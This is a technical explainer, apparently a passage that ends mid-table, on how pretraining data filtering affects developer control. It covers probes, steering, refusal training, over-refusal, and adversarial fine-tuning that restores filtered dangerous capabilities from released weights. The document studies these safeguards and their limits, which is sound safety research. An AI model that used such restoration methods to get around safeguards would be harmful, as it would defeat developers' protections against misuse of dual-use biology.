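# Measuring how controllable a capability remains after pretraining data filtering

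## What is filtered out, and what does later control mean?

Pretraining data filtering means removing or masking chosen text in a corpus before a developer first trains a language model on it. Developers have long filtered out abusive and pornographic web pages, and more recently scientific text that could help someone make a weapon, so that the finished model lacks some behaviour or skill. Researchers disagree about whether filtering also reduces the developer's later control over how the model handles the filtered subject, partly because they define and measure control differently.

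A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During pretraining, the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers can compute the loss on any kind of text. A high loss on medical articles and an ordinary loss on everything else is a quick sign that a model is bad at medicine in particular.

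Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does little else on command. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterward. Most of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. These are either sample answers to imitate or pairs of answers with the better one marked. During fine-tuning, the model learns to answer questions and to decline some of them. *Filtering vs finetuning* (Wu, 2021), a short essay on how to build an anti-racist model, described pretraining as "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning as "learning behavior". The split is rough because a base model also has tendencies, such as a readiness to write abuse, and filtering may not affect knowledge and tendencies in the same way.

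### What the filters remove

A filter's target content is the text it should catch. Researchers often call the subject of that text the forget domain and everything else the retain domain. To measure the filter's effect, they compare the filtered model with an unfiltered baseline, a model trained in the same way on a corpus that still contains the target content.

Toxic text is the older target. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the usual definition, "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett et al., 2024) sorts the filters for it into lists of blocked web addresses, lists of blocked words, and classifiers, which are small models that score each text. Meta, for instance, left pages from blocked addresses out of its corpus for Llama 3. All of these filters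 make mistakes. According to the survey, detoxifying a corpus tends to remove dialects and mentions of minority groups along with the abuse.

The newer target is dual-use knowledge, which serves legitimate science and also helps people who want to do harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into the antidote or the vaccine. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two models for biological sequences whose developers filtered the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. The UK's AI Security Institute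 notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish a model's weights. Makers of large language models have disclosed much less. The research group EleutherAI surveyed the field for its blog post *Deep Ignorance* and found companies that reported filtering for safety, but none that described the method, the amount of text removed or the effect on the model.

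Filters also differ in how much text they remove at a time. Document filtering drops a whole web page or article once a classifier or word list flags it. Token filtering removes only the words or word pieces that carry target content and keeps the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, support the token-level approach with figures from their own corpus, where the target was medicine. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. One page praised hydroponic farming for saving water and mentioned illness from E. coli and salmonella in passing, so a document filter would have to either keep that sentence or drop the whole page. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but about half the tokens in those documents were not medical by the token-level labels. Short fragments can also matter, as when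 GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Token filtering can use loss masking or removal, and the choice matters for later control. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words as context for the words around them, but it isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical word, so the model never processes the word. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but it also lets the model form some internal representation of the masked words. This may be useful if the developer wants the model to recognize medical content, but unwelcome if the aim is to keep the model ignorant of it.

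### Why filtering might weaken later control

Wu worried that even if a developer deleted every racist document from the corpus, a user could still ask the model for an essay in favour of a racist thesis. Nobody would have trained the model on what to do, so its response would depend on how it generalises from other essays. Wu compared filtering, in what he called a very imperfect analogy, to sheltering a child from racism instead of teaching the child what it is and how to oppose it. He also expected the case for filtering to weaken over time, because better models would infer more of what was missing and would need fewer examples to learn good behaviour in fine-tuning.

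Glarou and Jaggi (2026) similarly argue in *DETER* that filtering out dual-use knowledge gives the model no explicit signal about how to behave on that subject. For toxicity, the concern began with an empirical finding by Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, that toxicity filters made a model worse at identifying toxic text as well as less likely to write it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share dimensions, and one that is rare in training may become entangled with unrelated common ones. Changing the network's internal activity to suppress that concept would then disturb the others too.

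In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) take the argument furthest by concluding that developers should teach a model the answers it must refuse. They point out that dangerous and harmless virology questions share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so a model can separate them only if it represents what the dangerous answer would be. Without this training, they expect the model to over-refuse, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

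This reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that refusing takes understanding, and some refusals may need much less. As Rathi and Radford suggest, a model trained on a corpus without medical text may only have to detect unfamiliar words to decline medical questions. Distinguishing a safe question about a virus from a dangerous one, when both are inside the forget domain, would be a harder test.

The case for filtering is that a model that never acquired a capability has nothing for further training to bring out, whereas methods applied after the model has learned it may leave it in place. Post-training can teach a model to decline requests, but the capability stays in the weights, and further training can bring it out again. Post-hoc unlearning tries to remove the capability from a finished model. The usual comparison method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's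 internal response to text from the domain to be forgotten towards a random vector, while holding its response to other text steady. Many researchers doubt that this removes much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that survive underneath.

### Control by the developer, and control against everyone else

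The worry about filtering concerns developer control, which is how well the model's maker can detect, suppress or direct behaviour that involves the target content. The case for filtering concerns resistance to restoration, which is how hard it is for someone who holds the weights to give the model the filtered capability. Papers usually call this tamper resistance.

Filtering out a topic can leave a developer with less control over how a model handles it, as in this invented example. A developer trains two models in the same way, except that one corpus has had every text about picking locks removed. Both models then get the same post-training on two hundred questions about opening other people's locks, paired with polite refusals, and a few thousand ordinary questions, paired with ordinary answers. The unfiltered model already associates rakes, shims and tension wrenches with getting through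 a locked door, so it also declines a question phrased entirely in lock-picking jargon. The filtered model lacks that association, so it may answer a question about raking with gardening advice. It may also refuse to help with a jammed garden gate because the word "lock" appears.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights of both models. If a stranger fine-tunes the unfiltered model on fifty compliant answers, it stops refusing and gives good instructions, because the manuals were in its pretraining data. The same fine-tuning also stops the filtered model's refusals, but its instructions are nonsense. To improve them, the stranger must find the manuals and train the model on them for much longer. In this example, the filter lowers developer control and raises resistance to restoration. Real models may behave differently, and a filter could in principle raise both or lower both, so experimenters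 have to measure each one.

How much each sense matters depends on who can access the weights. Lee and colleagues assume a company that runs its model on its own servers and shows outsiders only the output. They treat attackers who have the weights as outside the scope of their method. O'Brien and colleagues assume that anyone can download and modify the model. In that case, the developer's refusal training still helps with ordinary users, but it doesn't constrain anyone willing to fine-tune the model. Resistance to restoration also has a gap, because a user can supply the missing material in the prompt without any training. O'Brien and colleagues test this as a separate attack.

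### The four measures

Several of the measures use activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept, such as toxicity, from the activations. Its accuracy bears on developer control because developers can hardly manage what they can't detect. A steering vector is a direction that the developer adds to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. How far it suppresses the target behaviour without spoiling the rest of the output also bears on developer control. Detoxification and refusal training are further training that teaches a model to avoid toxic text or to decline certain requests. They bear on developer control more directly because researchers measure what the model writes, including over-refusals. In adversarial fine-tuning, someone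 who wants the capability back trains the model further on target content, which tests the model's resistance to restoration.

The result of adversarial fine-tuning is usually a recovery cost: the tokens, examples or steps that the attacker needs to reach a stated level of the filtered capability. Glarou and Jaggi, following earlier work, take the unfiltered baseline as that level. Let L(n) be the filtered model's loss on unseen target text after n tokens of fine-tuning, and let L₀ be the loss of the unfiltered baseline on the same text. The recovery cost is then

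min { n : L(n) ≤ L₀ }.

For each model they use the learning rate and schedule that reach L₀ soonest, which is sensible because a poorly tuned attack would make any safeguard look stronger than it is. EleutherAI applies a looser test and counts a model as tamper-resistant if its score on dangerous-biology questions is still below the baseline's after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. It claims resistance rather than robustness because it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on high-quality data. Both definitions compare the model with the baseline, so they measure how much of the filter's effect the attacker has undone. A model that reaches the baseline's level is not necessarily dangerous, because a small baseline model may itself know little.

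### Three families of models

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from three sets of models, which their authors trained from scratch for the purpose.

| | Li and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1 billion (Olmo-1B) | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Main corpus | C4, a cleaned web crawl | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | DCLM, a general web corpus |
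| Target content | Toxic text | Medicine | Dual-use biology |
| What varies | 4chan text: 0 to 25%, in steps of 5 | No filter, document filter, token masking, token removal | No filter, weaker or stronger document filter |
| Training tokens | 20.1 to 25.7 billion | Grows with model size | 550 billion |
| Held fixed | Amount of clean text | Architecture and training recipe at each size | Architecture, settings and total tokens |
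| Measures applied | Probe, steering, detoxification | Probe, refusal training, adversarial fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |

Li and colleagues started with C4, which its makers had already cleaned, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, rather than filtering anything themselves. The model trained without 4chan text serves as the filtered model, and those trained on the mixtures as unfiltered baselines. The team trained two models on each of the six mixtures, using different random seeds. They acknowledge that a corpus that is a quarter 4chan is far from anything a developer would use, but they went that high to be sure of passing the point where toxic text stops helping.

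Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant so that no model would do worse for having less of it. Their largest mixture therefore has 5.6 billion more tokens than the clean corpus, an increase of 28%, so the model with the most toxic text also had the most text overall and the most training. By contrast, a developer who filters a tenth of a fixed corpus is left with less text, unless they add new pages or repeat old ones. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and not on probes, steering or detoxification. Their design can show what adding 4chan posts to clean text does, but it is weaker evidence about what deleting such posts would do. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the posts' toxicity from the effect of the variety that forum talk adds to a clean corpus.

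Rathi and Radford did delete data. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because models of a size they could afford to train show too little dangerous capability to measure, and they kept biology as the related subject that a good filter should leave intact. Their "medicine" is mainly clinical: symptoms, treatments, drugs, devices, physiology and virology. It leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare, so the filtered models were still trained on a fair amount of text about health. To find the medical tokens, they labelled a sample using an existing model's internal features and trained a small classifier on the labels. At each size they trained an unfiltered baseline and three filtered models, with the amount of text proportional to the parameter count. By the standard rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models would have been trained on about 36 billion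 tokens. For the refusal experiments, they first turned the 1.8-billion-parameter models into simple chatbots.

O'Brien and colleagues worked at a larger scale with a cruder filter. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 papers on weapons-relevant biology, and flagged any document that contained at least two of those terms. Training used 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final phase, called annealing, on 50 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality material. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document in both phases, which was 8.42% of documents in the first and 9.36% in the second. Their weaker filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it removed only the flagged documents that a classifier did not clear, which was 4.96% of documents.

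The filtered models trained on slightly more than one pass of their smaller corpus to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. This design is closer than the others to a developer's real decision, in which the training budget is fixed and some text is removed from the corpus. EleutherAI argues that any difference in capability is an effect of the filtering, since everything except the data is identical. That seems right, provided that "filtering" includes the loss of some harmless biology text and the small amount of repetition. However, the models had no instruction training, so they provide no evidence on how well a developer could teach a filtered model to refuse.

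Nobody applied all four measures to one model family. Rathi and Radford came closest, using two measures of developer control and one of resistance to restoration on models trained on the same corpus. The apparent disagreement between Li and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues about the value of filtering could come from their different measures, but also from differences in the subject removed, the model size, or whether text was added or removed.

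## How well can a filtered model still recognise the content that was removed?

Two studies used linear probes to compare filtered with unfiltered models. Li and colleagues found toxicity easier to read from a model trained on 4chan posts than from one trained without them. Rathi and Radford found medicine almost as easy to detect in models trained without medical text as in unfiltered models. Whether these results conflict depends on what a probe's score measures and how large the differences were.

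### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents toxicity. She starts with a few thousand texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. She runs each one through the finished model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations at one chosen place, such as the output of a particular layer at the last token. Each text now corresponds to a vector h. Using most of the texts, she fits a classifier by choosing a vector w and a number b so that

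w · h + b

is positive for as many of the toxic texts as possible and negative for the harmless ones. The classifier amounts to a flat boundary through the space of activations, and w is the direction at right angles to it. Finally, she applies the classifier to texts that she held back. The share that it labels correctly is the probe's accuracy, and if half of the texts are toxic, guessing would give 50%.

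High probe accuracy shows that a linear boundary can separate the activations for toxic and harmless texts at that place in the model. It does not show that the model uses this difference when it writes, or that changing it would change the output. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) warns that "decodability does not guarantee controllability", based on probing a protein model for signs of toxins.

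Another problem is that the probe does some learning of its own. Activations carry a lot of information about the input, including its words, so a flexible enough probe with enough examples could learn almost any labelling of the texts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from this learning. Their example was part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, a language model from 2018, where the probe had to assign each word one of 45 tags such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

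The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's extra flexibility barely improved its accuracy on the real tags but made it much better at memorising the random ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Even a linear probe memorises a lot, though, since it scored 71.2% on random tags with 45 to choose from.

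Hewitt and Liang also found that comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse the result. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe there relied on this. The same reversal could happen when comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one, even if both are tested with an identical probe, and the differences in accuracy are often about as small.

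Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. Some researchers adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed in a later test. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by reading only a state's position. The controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes still beat them, so position alone could not explain the probes' scores.

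Selectivity is only an approximate correction, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that identifies parts of speech by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the paper's probes, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels isolate what the probe itself learns, since the model's representations might make a random labelling easier to learn.

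### Why rare content might be harder to detect

Li and colleagues' idea that rare concepts become entangled with common ones would also explain why filtering might hurt probes. They treat each feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of activations. For features with directions v₁ to v_N, each of length 1, they define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

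E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|.

The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so entanglement runs from 0 (at right angles to every other feature) to 1 (on the same line as another feature). Li and colleagues take the absolute value because two features that point in opposite directions interfere as much as two that coincide. If toxicity had an entanglement of 0.8 with informality, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity would also move them 0.8 units along the informality direction. A probe would also score informal but harmless text as partly toxic.

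Some entanglement is unavoidable. For N features in M dimensions, with N greater than M, a result called the Welch bound says that the most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

√( (N − M) / ((N − 1) M) ).

With N = 12 and M = 4, the bound is √(8 / 44), or about 0.43. A set of directions reaches it only if every pair has the same absolute cosine. In four dimensions, at most six directions can meet that condition, so the true minimum for twelve features is somewhat higher.

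In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues varied how often a feature appeared in training. They generated sequences from three simple repeating processes (cyclic Markov chains) that shared the same four symbols, and counted each combination of process and symbol as a feature, twelve in all. They trained a four-layer network with only four dimensions for its main activations, and made one process rarer than the other two by varying amounts. For each amount, they trained ten networks from different random starting points. The common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the bound. The rare features were more entangled than that when data was scarce, but their entanglement fell sharply towards 0.8 as the team added examples.

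The experiment supports the idea that rare features get worse directions, at least when dimensions are very scarce. It is weaker evidence about how much this matters in a language model. The Welch bound never exceeds 1/√M, however many features there are. For the Olmo-1B models that Li and colleagues trained, which have a hidden size of 1,024, that is about 0.03, so the bound doesn't force toxicity to overlap much with any other feature. A rare concept may still end up badly entangled because training puts little pressure on the network to separate it, but only measurements on real models can show whether this happens.

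In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's representation of facts relates to how often those facts appear in its training data. For about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, they fitted a linear formula that turns the model's internal representation of the subject ("France") into its representation of the answer ("Paris"). To test the formula, they used it to edit the representation of one subject and checked whether the model then gave the answer that belonged to another. They call the success rate causality. In Olmo-7B, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data. Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in Olmo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J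 (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in Olmo-1B. These thresholds did not depend on how far into training the model reached them.

If the same holds for filtered content, the number of examples that get past the filter matters more than the percentage it catches. A filter that removed 99% of a million mentions would leave 10,000, which is above all three thresholds. Larger models would also need fewer remaining examples, although Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to show that size has an effect. Their evidence is correlational, and they deliberately left out looser associations, such as the link between an occupation and a gender. Toxicity is more like these associations than like the link between a country and its capital.

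One of their exceptions suggests that linear methods in general can miss knowledge a model has. Olmo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but causality for that relation was only 44%, and each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model had evidently learned these rare facts in a form that a single linear formula did not capture. A linear probe could give a weak result on a filtered model for the same reason.

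### Toxicity

The first evidence that filtering harms recognition came from fine-tuning rather than probes. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 that had been filtered in several ways, including with an inverse filter that removed the least toxic pages. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it on unseen examples. A probe is a classifier fitted to frozen activations, but fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so the filtered models could learn some of what they had missed in pretraining.

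| | Inverse filter | Unfiltered C4 | Strictest toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of C4 kept | 92.2% | 100% | 60.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 93.2 | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| ToxiGen | 91.4 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 82.1 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 75.6 |

The size of the loss depends heavily on the test. The strictest filter lowered the score by less than a point on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, but by 8.6 points on the fourth round of DynaHate, whose examples are adversarial. Elsewhere in the paper, Longpre and colleagues give a second set of scores for unfiltered C4, one of which differs from the table by 1.9 points. Small gaps here therefore mean little, but the DynaHate losses are too large to dismiss for that reason.

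The kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount. The strictest filter removed almost 40% of the corpus, and a model might do worse just from having less text. But in the same paper, a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 made the models slightly better at identifying toxicity. On the Pile, a more varied corpus, a toxicity filter that kept 60% of the text lowered scores on the fourth round of DynaHate by only 2.8 points, perhaps because the other sources made up for some of the loss.

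Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They compared two versions of Olmo-1B, one trained on C4 alone and one trained on a corpus that was a quarter 4chan. Olmo-1B has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, where a head is a component that gathers information from earlier words. They fitted a separate probe to each head's output at the last token, 384 probes in all, using four-fifths of a set of 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had rated for toxicity, and tested the probes on the rest.

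On average, probes were more accurate in the model whose training data included 4chan. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference, without a unit. The unit must be percentage points, because accuracies expressed as fractions can't differ by more than 1. The gain is about 0.9 points, or roughly 17 more correct answers out of the 1,792 test texts. In an appendix, they call the overall increase slight.

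The effect is small for such an extreme change in the corpus. A single probe's sampling error on that many texts is about a point, so the gain is detectable only because it is averaged over 384 heads. Those heads are far from independent, since they all belong to the same two models and were tested on the same texts. The interval describes the difference between these two models, and another pair with different random seeds might give a different result. Li and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.0002, which is much larger than such a narrow interval would suggest, so the two figures probably come from different tests.

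They put more weight on the shape of the distribution. The model trained with 4chan had more heads at the top end, where probes are most accurate. This could matter in practice even if the average hardly moved, because the steering method they use intervenes only on the most accurate heads, so a developer who needs 30 good heads can ignore the other 354. However, they show this tail only as a graph, and only for the corpus with 25% 4chan, so it is unclear how quickly the tail grows at the lower levels a developer might consider.

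Li and colleagues ran two more checks. In the first, they trained new probes on a different set of toxic comments and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan data. The difference is in the expected direction, but deciding which items are toxic is a matter of judgement. The clean model's list included "hate", "fool" and more than one ethnic slur, so the model evidently represented toxicity to some extent without training on any 4chan posts. In the second check, they gave the models four worked examples and asked whether a ToxiGen text was toxic. The answers improved steadily as the share of 4chan data in training rose.

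There is fairly good evidence that toxicity filtering harms recognition, and the best comes from Longpre and colleagues' adversarial tests. Li and colleagues' probes show an effect in the same direction, but it is small on average and was measured on an easier dataset. They report no control task, so part of the effect could come from words that had become easier to identify. ToxiGen's toxic texts target 13 groups, and 4chan posts mention many of these groups often. A suitable control would give each group a random label and check whether probes on the 4chan model also learned those labels more easily.

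### Medicine

Rathi and Radford's probes classified individual tokens as medical or not, using about 2 million labelled tokens and the best layer of each model. Probes on small models trained with token filtering did somewhat worse than those on the unfiltered baseline. The gap shrank as model size increased and had almost closed at 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford give the scores only as a graph, but they describe the filtered models as only marginally worse.

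The filtered models' ability to recognise medical text is surprising if it requires medical knowledge, because they clearly had little. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, the answer from the largest model trained with loss masking was bullying, peer pressure and social media. They explain the recognition as they explain refusals, by arguing that a filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words. That would not work for toxic writing, which is mostly made of ordinary words that appear many times in the harmless sentences a filtered model is trained on.

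The probe may also, more simply, have learned a list of medical words. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe memorised random tags for much of ELMo's vocabulary from about 40,000 sentences. Rathi and Radford's probe had 2 million tokens and only two labels. A word list would label many tokens correctly, though not all, because "virus" is a medical term in one document and a computing term in another. Rathi and Radford report no control task, so their result is weak evidence that the filtered models represent medicine as a subject.

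A developer who only wants to flag medical questions needs a detector that works, whatever it relies on. The detector doesn't have to use the filtered model's activations. For example, the developer could run users' prompts through the classifier that Rathi and Radford built to filter the corpus. That classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.894 on web text.

Filtering affects recognition more when the developer has to draw distinctions within the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes to tell neurology from infectious disease, using papers from medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. If the filtered models represent only that a word is unfamiliar, their representations of the two fields should be similar. Probes on models trained with token filtering did substantially worse at this than probes on the baseline, though they separated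 either field from non-medical text about as well. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine-grained control over several filtered subjects.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The models trained with document filtering did about as well as the baseline, perhaps because a document filter leaves many medical words in the pages it keeps, so the loss seems to come specifically from token filtering. Rathi and Radford also ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters, the smallest size in their main experiments. Token filtering also lowered performance on the easier test at that size, but that gap closed in larger models. It is unknown whether the gap would also close for neurology and infectious disease. Separating a harmless virology question from a dangerous one would probably be harder still, because the two may share more vocabulary than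 neurology and infectious disease, which use largely different words.

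## Does filtering make activation steering less effective?

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, whereas a probe only reads them, so steering tests more directly whether a developer can suppress toxic output. Li and colleagues steered their Olmo-1B models away from toxicity, and the models trained on some 4chan text ended up less toxic than the one trained on none. This supports the view that filtering weakens developer control. However, the size of the effect depends on the toxicity test and on how much damage to the rest of the model's output a developer will accept. The evidence also covers only toxicity, since neither Rathi and Radford nor O'Brien and colleagues steered their models.

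### How inference-time intervention works

The steering method was inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and other colleagues had introduced two years earlier to make models more truthful. Their paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), mainly used LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They turned TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labeled true or false.

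They first looked for the attention heads that carried the most information about truth by fitting a separate probe to each head, as Li and colleagues later did for toxicity. Many probes did no better than guessing on unseen pairs, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes.

The candidate steering directions for each of these heads included the probe's weight vector and the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. The second raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's vector and 31.2% for random directions.

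During generation, the method shifts the chosen heads along their directions at every new token. Let xₗ be the model's main activation vector as it enters layer l, let aₕ be the output of head h in that layer, and let Qₕ be the matrix that carries this output back into the main vector. The attention part of the layer normally adds the sum of Qₕaₕ to xₗ. With the intervention, it computes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ (aₕ + α σₕ θₕ).

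Here θₕ is the head's direction, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength. θₕ is zero for heads that the developer doesn't steer. To reduce toxicity, θₕ must point from toxic text towards harmless text. A strength of 8 moves each chosen head's activations by eight standard deviations. This is far outside their usual range, which is a good reason to limit the number of heads.

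The developer chooses the number of heads and the strength by trial. Li, Patel and colleagues tried many combinations and settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15. As they increased the strength, their combined score rose and then fell, because a strongly steered model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which is never false but rarely helpful.

The added term doesn't depend on the text, so a developer can compute it once and write it into the model's constants, which adds almost no computation when the model runs. Anyone who has the weights could subtract it again. Steering can therefore give the developer more control over a capability, but it doesn't make the capability harder for others to restore.

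### Why toxicity scores are not enough

Steering can lower a model's toxicity score by making it write gibberish, so Li and colleagues also measured each steered model's loss (cross-entropy, as in pretraining) on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. At a loss of 2.60, the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 7.4%, compared with about 4.0% at a loss of 3.23.

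Some damage may be unavoidable. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which every concept is a separate set of words. They proved that, for small strengths, steering raises the loss by approximately

c · α².

Each possible next token has a log ratio, which measures how much more likely the token is after texts that express the concept than after texts that don't. The value of c is half the variance of this log ratio over the tokens the model might produce next, averaged over contexts. A variance can't be negative, so a small shift in either direction does some harm or, at best, none.

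Real models are messier, but the team found the same U-shaped curve near zero in eleven of them. At very high strengths the loss levelled off because the output hardly depended on the prompt any more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues advise developers to set a limit on the extra loss and then choose the strength with the most effect within that limit. Since c depends on the model, the same strength can damage two models by different amounts, so a fair comparison should hold the loss equal rather than the strength.

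### What adding 4chan text did

Li and colleagues steered 30 heads in each model at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). They sampled 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater, scored the models' outputs from 0 to 100.

Without steering, the models' toxicity on ToxiGen rose as the share of 4chan text went from 0 to 20%. With steering, it fell until the share reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. This pattern appeared at all three strengths. The detailed results cover the clean model and the one with 10% 4chan text:

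| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

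At every steering strength, the 10% model is less toxic than the clean model on both tests, although it is more toxic without steering. Under strong steering, the difference is 17 points on ToxiGen and 6 on RealToxicityPrompts. But strong steering also raises the 10% model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, so part of the difference may come from steering damaging the 10% model more.

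The clean model's loss closely followed the square law, rising by 0.03, 0.12 and 0.28 at the three strengths, where the law predicts 0.03, 0.12 and 0.27. The 10% model's loss rose by 0.03, 0.23 and 0.61, faster than the law predicts. Li and colleagues don't discuss the reason. One possible reason is that activations vary more along the toxicity direction in a model trained on a lot of abuse. Because the method measures strength in standard deviations, the same nominal strength would then produce a larger shift.

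Medium and strong steering did more damage to the 10% model per unit of strength, which complicates the argument from entanglement. If 4chan text gives toxicity a direction that overlaps less with other features, steering along it should do less damage elsewhere. The argument can still be right if steering removes more toxicity from the 10% model for the same amount of damage, but testing that requires comparing the models at equal loss.

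### The comparison at equal loss

Li and colleagues published no such comparison, but their table contains enough to calculate one. Under medium steering, the 10% model has a loss of 2.85. The clean model reaches that loss somewhere between medium steering (2.72) and strong steering (2.88), at a fraction of

(2.85 − 2.72) / (2.88 − 2.72) = 0.81

of the way. On a straight line between the two settings, its ToxiGen score there is 28.31 − 0.81 × 8.49, or about 21.4. The same calculation for RealToxicityPrompts gives about 14.7. The 10% model's actual scores are 8.19 and 14.28, so it has a large advantage on ToxiGen and almost none on RealToxicityPrompts.

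The next table repeats the calculation at every loss where one steered model has a published result and the other's can be interpolated. Asterisks mark interpolated values.

| Loss | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5* | 16.3 | 23.8* | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4* | 20.4 | 18.1* |
| 2.85 | 21.4* | 8.2 | 14.7* | 14.3 |
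| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8* | 13.3 | 13.7* |

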